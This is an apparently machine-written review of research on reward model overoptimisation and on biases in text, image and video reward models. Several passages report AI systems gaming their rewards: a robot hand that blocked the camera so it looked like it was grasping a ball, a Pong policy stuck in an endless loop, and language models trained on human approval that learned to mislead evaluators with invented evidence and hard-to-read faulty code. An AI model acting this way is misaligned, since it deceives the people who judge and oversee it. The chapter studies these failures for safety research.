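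No choice of trusted measure is neutral, and even an answer key may contain mistakes. Researchers can use these experiments to detect when a learned score departs from the chosen measure, but not to establish that the measure captures what people value. The experiments also favour tasks where the measure is easy to compute, so most use games, small simulations or short texts. A policy in a grid of 100 squares has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that writes advertisements for millions of people.

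### Robots that only looked successful

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which trained policies on contractors' comparisons of short clips, already had this design. The researchers also ran a version in which a program replaced the contractors and always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward. Comparing the two versions shows whether a policy does badly because of the learning method, in which case it also does badly with the program's perfect labels, or because of the contractors' labels.

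On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 human judgements with 350, 700 and 1,400 judgements from the program. Across the robot tasks and the Atari games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, which was enough to learn most of the tasks. On some tasks, training on human comparisons produced better results than training on the true reward. The researchers think this happened because people gave credit for partial progress, which made the task easier to learn. A measure that is good for judging the final result may therefore be a poor training signal.

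These results were encouraging, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same research, also describes a failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. Evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Someone had to notice the problem first, which was easy because anyone looking from another angle can tell whether a hand is holding a ball.

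### Summaries that got worse

The robot hand is a single anecdote. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tracked how summary quality rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised several policies against it, letting each one move further from the starting model than the last. To measure quality, they collected new human judgements comparing the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

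A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less while the reward model's predictions kept rising, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. This is good evidence that overoptimisation happens with real people's preferences on a task outside chat. However, testing each level of optimisation requires a new batch of paid comparisons, so the study couldn't map in detail how the point where summaries start to get worse depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data.

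### Two curves for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a model. They defined the true goal as the score given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. The instructions covered many kinds of writing, so the setting is close to chat, but the method would work with any output that a model can score.

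To say how hard they had pushed each policy, Gao and colleagues measured its KL divergence from the starting model in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-k selection, a formula that they took from the summarisation study gives this distance directly:

distance = log k − (k − 1)/k

If a candidate scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's outputs, best-of-k selection makes it k · u^(k−1) times as likely as before, because it has to outscore k − 1 others. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, which is log k plus (k − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of k random draws, the average of log u is −1/k, which gives the formula. Choosing among 12 candidates moves the policy about 1.57 nats, choosing among 1,000 moves it 5.9 nats, and choosing among 60,000 moves it only 10 nats.

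Write d for the square root of the distance and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model. The results followed two curves:

best-of-k selection: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

α sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both constants depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-k selection would peak at d = 2, or about 148 candidates, with a gain of 1. At 60,000 candidates the gain would have fallen to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they already had.

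With reinforcement learning, both the improvement and the later decline happened over a far larger distance than with best-of-k selection. A limit of 4 nats therefore has a different effect on each method, and an engineer who switches methods can't keep the old limit. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the smaller reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

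Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could move further before their gains wore off. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while passing over the same data four times did not raise it. Policy size had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance.

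The widely used penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the smaller reward model's score at any given distance, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, engineers still have to find the right place to stop, as Jiang and colleagues had to when they chose a checkpoint, or saved stage of training, for Facebook's advertising model.

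### Why the goal falls as well as stalling

Random error alone doesn't explain these curves. When quality and noise follow independent bell curves, as in the earlier example of choosing among 16 advertisements, each extra point of score brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of quality:

fraction = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but it is never negative. The gold scores did fall, so something else must have gone wrong.

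Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimised policies produce outputs unlike those in the training data, and that the reward model's score is less closely linked to quality for such outputs. For instance, longer answers might always be better within the training data, so the reward model would give longer answers higher scores, even beyond the point where extra length adds nothing. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

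Tien, He and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this mechanism in simulated robots, for which they knew the true reward. Their reward models predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but policies optimised against them often did badly because the models rewarded features that accompany success without causing it. For example, if a robot arm moves slowly in every good clip once it reaches a cup, a reward model can predict the comparisons well by rewarding slow movement. A policy trained on that model may then move slowly without ever reaching the cup. Irrelevant features, noisy labels and missing information about the robot's situation all made such mistakes worse.

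As expected from the theory, low error on held-out comparisons did not protect against this, because the held-out clips came from the same source as the training clips. A more useful test would include clips that show the accompanying feature without the real goal, or the goal without the feature, such as a slow arm that misses the cup and a fast one that reaches it. But designers have to think of the feature first, and with images or text there may be thousands of candidates.

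Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and related methods by measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs to human-written ones. The win rate followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, which fit with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length during training changed the balance between win rate and distance from the starting model. It didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only problem. GPT-4 may have had its own biases, so this study is weaker evidence about human preferences than the summarisation study.

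### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of possible outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy may move K nats from the starting model, and M comparisons are available. For any given prompt, a fraction p of the possible outputs are relevant. They prove that

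gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The minimum contains two separate limits. First, a policy that stays within K nats of the starting model can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of n draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with n. If every output is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%.

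Moving the policy much further than log(pM) nats therefore won't help and may do harm, since the data can't support further gains. A company would have to square the number of relevant comparisons to double the useful distance.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-k selection reached for each number. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on the square root of M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the proposed rule when the labels contained realistic noise. Results for the larger reward models supported the proposed rule more clearly. Overall,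 the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

The proof also assumes that comparisons give no information about outputs that nobody compared. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new outputs, so it's a little surprising that the rule fits as well as it does. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted outputs from the starting model instead of training a policy. It is therefore still unknown whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning with real people's preferences.

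### Wrong answers that are harder to detect

In the studies that use a gold model, the labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second kind of overoptimisation, in which the labels differ from what people want. The robot hand was an example, and a later study measured the same problem in text.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval. They used two tasks where they could reliably check the answers. The models answered questions about long passages, which had an answer key, and wrote programs, which the researchers could test. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

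Training made the models better at convincing people, but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. When answering questions, the trained models argued more convincingly for wrong answers, sometimes with cherry-picked or invented evidence. When programming, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks people tended to run.

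A company that looked only at approval ratings would have concluded that training had succeeded. Nobody instructed the models to mislead, but if people can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, a policy earns the same reward for either, and for hard questions the wrong one may be easier to produce. The time limit probably matters a good deal, since people with an hour and the ability to run more tests would catch more errors. But many people who label data or read advertisements have less than three minutes, so the limit is fairly realistic.

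### Rewards for recommending products

The evidence so far comes from comparisons or from substitutes for human approval. Recommender systems usually learn from records of behaviour, where the same method gives a trusted measure of a narrower goal, predicting what a customer will choose next. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to generate the title of a customer's next item from their recent history on Amazon or Yelp. They split the records by date, so the test items came from later interactions than the training items.

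One recommendation experiment compared several rewards. A simple rule gave 1 point for naming the exact next item and 0 for anything else. A variation also penalized wrong items, with larger penalties for those the model had ranked higher. A "semantic" reward used a text model to measure how similar the generated title was to the correct one. A "collaborative" reward was the score that SASRec, an older recommender, gave the generated item. The last two look more informative than the simple rule because they can give partial credit to a near miss.

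The trusted measure, NDCG@10, gives 1 for placing the correct item first in a list of ten, 0.63 for second place, 0.29 for tenth and 0 if the item is missing. The results for two Amazon categories were:

| Reward used in training | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 0.126 | 0.076 |
| Exact match | 0.122 | 0.073 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.039 | 0.031 |
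| Score from SASRec | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| No new training: SASRec used directly | 0.081 | 0.037 |

During training, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising even when ranking quality was falling. In the last two rows, SASRec was a reasonable recommender when it ranked products directly, but a policy trained to maximise its scores was only about half as good. This suggests that a score can rank a catalogue well enough and still be a bad target for optimisation.

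The exact-match reward tracked ranking quality throughout, which is not very surprising because it rewards almost the same thing that the trusted measure records. The study suggests that a company that can state its goal as a rule and check it easily should be reluctant to replace that rule with a richer learned score. But the study doesn't show that exact matching benefits customers. No customer in the experiment saw a recommendation, and the next item in someone's history may be a disappointing purchase or something they would have found without help.

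Tan and colleagues also examined a recommender trained with a version of DPO. For industrial products, the implicit reward increasingly favoured correct items over wrong ones while ranking quality declined. The changes for toys were too small to interpret. Neither learned reward in the table came from people comparing products, so the experiment is evidence about reward hacking in recommendation generally, not about preference comparisons.

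### Fresh labels and groups of reward models

If the problem is that the policy moves beyond the training data, an obvious remedy is to collect labels on its new behavior. Christiano and colleagues collected new labels throughout training. When they instead fitted the reward model only to comparisons gathered at the start, a policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the ball in play in an endless loop.

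Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh labels might help. Suppose training is divided into m stages of equal d, with a new reward model trained before each one. If α and β stay the same and the values of d add up across stages, the total gain rises by β · d · log m. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a policy trained to d = 5 against one fixed reward model gains 0.98, down from a peak of 1.36. With four stages, it gains 1.11 in each, or 4.44 in total. This result is calculated rather than measured, and the formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Adding stages also leaves the losses from ordinary random noise unchanged.

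A cheaper remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same purpose. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of several models, which reduces errors that differ from one model to another. A more cautious method uses the lowest score in the group. For example, five models might give an advertisement with a false promise scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and −1, and all give an honest one 1.5. The false promise ranks higher by average score (2 to 1.5), but the honest advertisement ranks higher by lowest score (1.5 to −1).

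Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested cautious methods of this kind with a gold model. For best-of-k selection, the methods nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for distance prevented it without lowering performance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training, but that some reward hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes. If all five models in the advertising example had given the false promise a 3, taking the lowest score would have made no difference.

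Neither remedy helps when labellers misjudge what they see. If they believe a persuasive wrong answer, their new comparisons will reinforce it, and every model trained on those comparisons will learn the same mistake. These labellers need more time, better tools or a different view. The white lines in the robot hand experiment gave labellers this kind of help.

### Changing how people make comparisons

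Engineers can also try to get people to choose in the way the learning method assumes they do. Most methods assume that people compare total rewards, but the theoretical work described earlier suggests that they compare how far each decision falls short of the best one available. A clip of someone winning the lottery shows a higher total reward than a clip of someone losing, but the shortfall is the same because both people made the same poor decision to buy a ticket.

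*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could be steered towards either rule. Participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. The researchers therefore knew the reward people were supposed to apply, and hid it from the learning method. They tried showing participants the total or shortfall for each clip, teaching them to calculate it themselves, and changing only the wording of the question.

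| What the researchers changed | Rule they encouraged | People (changed/control) | Did choices fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the calculated value | Total reward | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the calculated value | Shortfall | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule in the same game | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Taught the rule in the same game | Shortfall | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
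| Taught the rule, then used a new game | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then used a new game | Shortfall | 10/10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" | Total reward | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Asked which path reflected "better decision-making" | Shortfall | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column reports how often the learned reward led to nearly optimal behaviour, which the researchers judged from graphs without a statistical test. Showing people the calculated values worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Teaching and rewording could be used in practice, but the groups were very small.

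Choices that fitted the assumed rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model. When participants learned to compare total rewards in the same game, their choices fitted the rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from them led to good behaviour less often than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from comparisons of totals, which carry less of the information needed to choose good actions. The same problem appears in the theory.

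Changing the question also had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked another group of ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points already earned and the prospects at the end of the clip. The question produced no statistically significant shift towards that rule, but it did produce one towards the shortfall rule.

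When the researchers taught people a rule and then moved them to a new game, the control group's choices fitted the shortfall rule better than the taught group's choices fitted the total-reward rule. Adapting the learning method to people may therefore be easier than adapting people to the method. It is also less risky outside the laboratory. In the delivery game, everyone had learned the same rewards, so the researchers could check that a new question changed only how people expressed them. A company that asks viewers which video was a "better decision" instead of which they preferred has no known rewards to check the answers against, and the answers may reflect a different value.

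## Audits of image and video reward models

Researchers have no objective measure of a good picture to check an image reward model against, so they audit the model in two stages. First, they hold the prompt fixed, vary one attribute of the image and compare the scores. If the prompt is "a photo of a doctor", a man and a woman in the same pose, coat and lighting should score the same on average. Then they optimise images against the reward model and check whether the higher-scoring attribute becomes more common.

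A small gap in a reward model's scores can have a large effect on a generator trained with it. Suppose that half of the doctors a generator depicts are men, and that the reward model scores the men 0.2 points higher but otherwise treats both groups alike. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would prefer the man in a matched pair only 55% of the time. But a policy that maximises the usual reinforcement learning objective, with a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, multiplies the odds of depicting a man by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so 88% of its doctors will be men. With β at 0.05, 98% will be.

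### Mislearned and unwanted preferences

A gap in scores may mean that the reward model failed to learn what labellers preferred, or that it learned a preference its designers didn't want. Suppose labellers comparing pictures of kitchens always choose the sharper one, and the sharper pictures happen to be sunnier. The model may learn to reward sunlight, which is a mislearned preference. But if labellers choose sunny kitchens even when the prompt asks for a kitchen at night, then a model that rewards sunlight predicts their choices correctly, and the preference is unwanted only because the designers hoped for pictures that match the prompt.

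New comparisons in which sunlight and sharpness vary separately would correct a preference the model had mislearned, but they would only reinforce one that labellers do hold and designers don't want. To remove an unwanted preference of that kind, designers have to change the question they ask labellers, who the labellers are, or how they use the score.

Several controls can help tell the two apart. The most direct is to check the original comparisons. If labellers chose sunny and dull kitchens equally often when both were equally sharp, the model's higher scores for sunny kitchens did not come from them. Auditors can also score their images with the model the developers started from, because labellers can't have caused a gap that existed before preference training. They can ask new people to judge the audit's images under the original instructions. Finally, they can train a reward model on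 labels with a known bias and compare the model's bias with that of the labels. None of the image and video audits below used all of these controls.

### How the image reward models learned their scores

Nearly every audit covers the same three families of image reward models. All three were trained on preference comparisons, but the labellers received quite different instructions.

| Reward model | Who compared the images | What the instructions emphasised | Training data |
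|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Anonymous users of a web app, who wrote their own prompts | Personal preference | Over 500,000 images with users' choices |
| HPSv2 | Annotators, who ranked groups of images | Aesthetic appeal, image quality and fit to the prompt | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs |
| ImageReward | Annotators, who first rated each image separately | Fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 comparisons |

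PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, so CLIP is a natural control for them. ImageReward is built on a different image-and-text model, BLIP. Later versions of HPS include HPSv2.1, whose training data is unreleased, and HPSv3, which was trained on real photographs as well as generated images.

### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares two generated faces. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, produced a less attractive version of the same face, with no obvious flaws. The preference models PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion image higher. One chosen pair is weak evidence, but the rest of the study tests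 both people and reward models more systematically.

The researchers asked people to rank the four faces in each of 20 sets, and analysed the answers of 47 participants. The researchers told participants that every face was AI-generated, although half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. For the main test, the researchers used only the two real photographs in each set, because a difference in generation quality could not explain a preference between two real photographs.

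Participants tended to give a higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the bias without removing it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

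The researchers simulated a leaderboard to show that this effect could distort rankings. They selected attractive generated faces, with an average rating of 67.9, and unattractive real ones, with an average of 34.1, then replayed participants' choices as a tournament. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which on the usual Elo scale means roughly a two-in-three chance of winning a comparison. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller margin, they led by about 12 points. The researchers picked the images for this demonstration, so the figures do not measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

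To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity photographs. They changed 40 attributes one at a time, four times each, which gave 16,000 images, and scored them all with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score of any attribute for four of the five preference models:

| Reward model | Correlation between score and edits to attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
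|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for either control. CLIP's scores were most closely related to heavy makeup, which lowered them, and the LAION aesthetic predictor's scores to blond hair. Since several of the preference models started from CLIP, this suggests that preference training introduced the bias. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the LAION model as a predictor of human aesthetic preferences, which makes it a weaker control than it seems.

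The editing tool may have changed other things besides attractiveness, such as image quality. Real photographs avoid this problem. In two separate datasets of them, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels. This weaker relationship accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's bias is weaker because its instructions refer least to personal taste. Its annotators also described each image and gave it numerical ratings before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. The participants' response to the two wordings supports this idea. But ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting model and training images, either of which could explain the weaker bias. A proper test would be to train the same model twice on the same images, changing only the instructions.

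When images were optimised for the reward, the bias could override the prompt. The researchers asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each image in 20 steps to raise its HPSv2.1 score. They used a separate predictor to rate attractiveness from 0 to 1 across 5,000 images per generator. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. A user who wanted an ordinary or ugly face would have got a more attractive one with a higher reward score.

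This looks more like an unwanted preference than a mislearned one, since people showed the same bias as the models. Even the models' disregard for the prompt may reflect what labellers did. HPSv2's annotators had instructions to put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt, so they may well have chosen a pretty face when the prompt asked for an ugly one. Counting their choices on such prompts would show whether they did.

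Once designers have decided that they don't want a preference, they can try to subtract it. Mannering and colleagues used

corrected score = score + a · attractiveness + b

and chose a and b so that the corrected score said as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. After they fitted these numbers on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation for HPSv3 fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on 9,000 others. The correction needs no new comparisons, but it depends on the attractiveness predictor.

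### Race, gender and sexualised images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran both stages of an audit for race and gender. In the first stage, they used PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and VQAScore to score three existing collections of matched images in which mainly the subject's race or gender varied. VQAScore is the probability that a vision model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows the text, so it involves no preference comparisons.

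HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, whether the prompt was flattering or used a word such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. The size of the gaps behind these rankings varied. Both kinds of bias are objectionable, but a constant advantage for White faces would change who appears in pictures generally, while a link between race and bad character would change who appears as a liar.

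On average, about 27 of the 30 prompt terms with the largest score gaps between male and female faces were occupations. The models tended to score male faces higher for jobs held mostly by men, according to US labour statistics, and female faces higher for jobs held mostly by women. Male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but the reverse did not happen. The gaps shrank when the images included uniforms and workplaces, apparently because the models rely less on gender when the picture contains better evidence of the person's job.

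For the second stage, the researchers used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it builds an image. They first tested prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", covering two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 activities. A classifier judged whether each image was "not safe for work" (NSFW). Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the strongest effect of the scores tested, and in one generator it raised the share of flagged images by 25 points.

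None of those prompts asked for nudity. But Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, contained sexual material, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse images in it. Its users wrote their own prompts, so some of them presumably asked for sexual pictures and then picked the most explicit. A model that undresses a woman holding a sandwich has mislearned their preference if they picked explicit images only when they had asked for them, but has learned it correctly if they also did so for ordinary prompts. Researchers could check by setting aside the sexual prompts and counting how often users picked the more explicit image for the rest.

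The researchers also tested whether optimisation changes a subject's race. They searched for noise that would make a generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, then optimised each image with the same neutral prompt. Afterwards, a classifier labelled as White 89.2% of the non-White subjects optimised with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. Optimising with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male.

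Any disturbance to the noise might push the image back to a White subject, because image generators show White doctors by default. The researchers needed 400 steps of searching to find noise that produced anyone else. The best evidence against this explanation is that non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White when the researchers optimised the noise to lower the score, which also disturbed it. As a further comparison, they optimised a score that was calculated only from fine detail in the pixels and not learned from data.

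CLIP's 36.2% shows that part of the shift towards White subjects can occur without preference training. But the difference between CLIP and HPSv2 does not isolate the labellers' influence. Each score has its own scale, and the researchers had to weight them differently, so the optimisation may have been stronger for one than for another. The classifier was also built on CLIP, so it may share some errors with the models it was used to assess.

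ImageReward is one of the worst models here, although it was the least biased towards attractive faces. Instructions that emphasise fidelity may keep some of the labellers' taste in faces out of the data, but they evidently don't prevent every bias.

### From labels to videos

To learn where such a bias enters video generators, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced it from the human comparisons to the finished videos in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. Developers often tune these generators with image reward models applied to individual frames. The researchers began with the labels, using pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Labellers favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Neither split is large enough to rule out chance. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least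 as uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and about half the time for Pick-a-Pic.

Next, they generated 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, and scored them with prompts that did not mention gender. Finally, they tuned a video generator on each reward model and prompted it for videos of "a person" of a given ethnicity doing each of 42 activities. Three vision-language models identified the person's gender, and their labels closely matched human judgements in a check of 400 videos.

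| Reward model | Labellers' choices | Average score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the tuned generator's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP for the score, untuned generator for the videos) | None | −0.07 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men ahead in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women ahead in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
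| Trained to prefer men | Men always preferred | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | Women always preferred | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows come from reward models that Cai and colleagues trained on 2.94 million artificial comparisons each. Both models learned the planted preference and passed it on to the generator. Preference training can therefore transmit an unwanted bias even when the reward model learns its training data accurately.

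The evidence for HPSv2.0 is similar. CLIP had almost no gender gap, the labels favoured men, and the reward model trained on them strongly favoured men. But the original pairs were not matched for quality. If the images of men in HPDv2 had better lighting or fewer deformed hands, labellers may have been choosing quality, and the model may have learned to favour men instead. Asking people to compare the researchers' newer images, which were made to specification, would distinguish a preference for men from a preference for quality.

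The size of a score gap is a poor guide to its effect. After a generator was tuned on HPSv2.1, which has a small preference for women, the share of men fell from 90% to 61%. The planted preference produced a smaller change, even though its gap was seven times as big. CLIP has nearly the same gap as HPSv2.1, so tuning a generator on CLIP would have been a valuable control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the fall came from HPSv2.1's preference and how much from tuning in general.

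A published video generator is another example. Its developers had also tuned it with HPSv2.1 and two other models, and the imbalance towards men grew slightly, from 88% to 92% of videos. Auditing a reward model alone can therefore warn of bias, but whoever deploys a generator still has to audit its output.

The findings on ethnicity are less consistent. White people appeared in about 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but this may only reflect how often they appeared in the images overall. On the researchers' own test images, HPSv2.0 gave White people slightly lower scores than average, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPSv2 ranked White faces first. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the test set.

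Cai and colleagues also report that tuning on HPSv2.0 sharply reduced the over-representation of White people when the prompt did not specify ethnicity, but this is probably an artefact of how they calculated it. They studied seven groups, so their measure should compare each group's share with one-seventh. The published values are consistent only if they instead compared it with one divided by the number of groups that actually appeared. If so, White people appeared in about 89% of videos before tuning and in 87% to 93% afterwards, depending on the reward model.

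### Brightness, composition and colour

Style biases are less harmful than biases about people, but they show that two reward models trained on human choices can favor opposite styles. Shen and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of an image. For each task, they generated 16 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the generator on these pairs with DPO, repeating the process for nine public reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

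Generators trained on HPSv2's choices produced bright images with vivid colours and a lot of detail. PickScore's choices led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. The researchers judged this by looking at examples, and did not measure brightness or colour. The effect depended on the generator. BrushNet already made vibrant images, so HPSv2 pushed it into garishness, while FLUX.1 Fill made plain ones and benefited. Ratings by GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 100, fit this description:

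| Reward model used to choose pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random pairs | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average ranking of all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The random pairs serve as a control, showing that the extra training alone did not improve the images. When the researchers used HPSv2 with more candidates or more training, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all improved, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence of quality when they share a bias. GPT-4 agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2, so its ratings are only moderately strong evidence against HPSv2.

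Averaging the rankings worked well for both generators, probably because opposite preferences in colour cancel out. Averaging would not remove a shared preference for attractive faces.

It is unclear whether either model learned the wrong brightness preference. PickScore's users and HPSv2's annotators may have liked different things, or one dataset's brighter images may have been better in some other way. Brightness is unusually easy to audit because a researcher can brighten an image by 10% and change nothing else. Scoring both versions with the models and asking people to choose between them would show whether the models exaggerate people's preferences or match them.

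### A comparison with text reward models

Text is built from a finite set of tokens (words or pieces of words), so auditors can test all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models for chat score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Most developers had trained these models on preference comparisons between answers.

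Two models from the same developer gave different results. One scored "love" highest and gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs. The other scored "freedom" highest, and fragments of computer code filled much of the bottom of its list. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In the second model, "homosexuals" scored below "jihadists" and was almost the lowest-scoring token.

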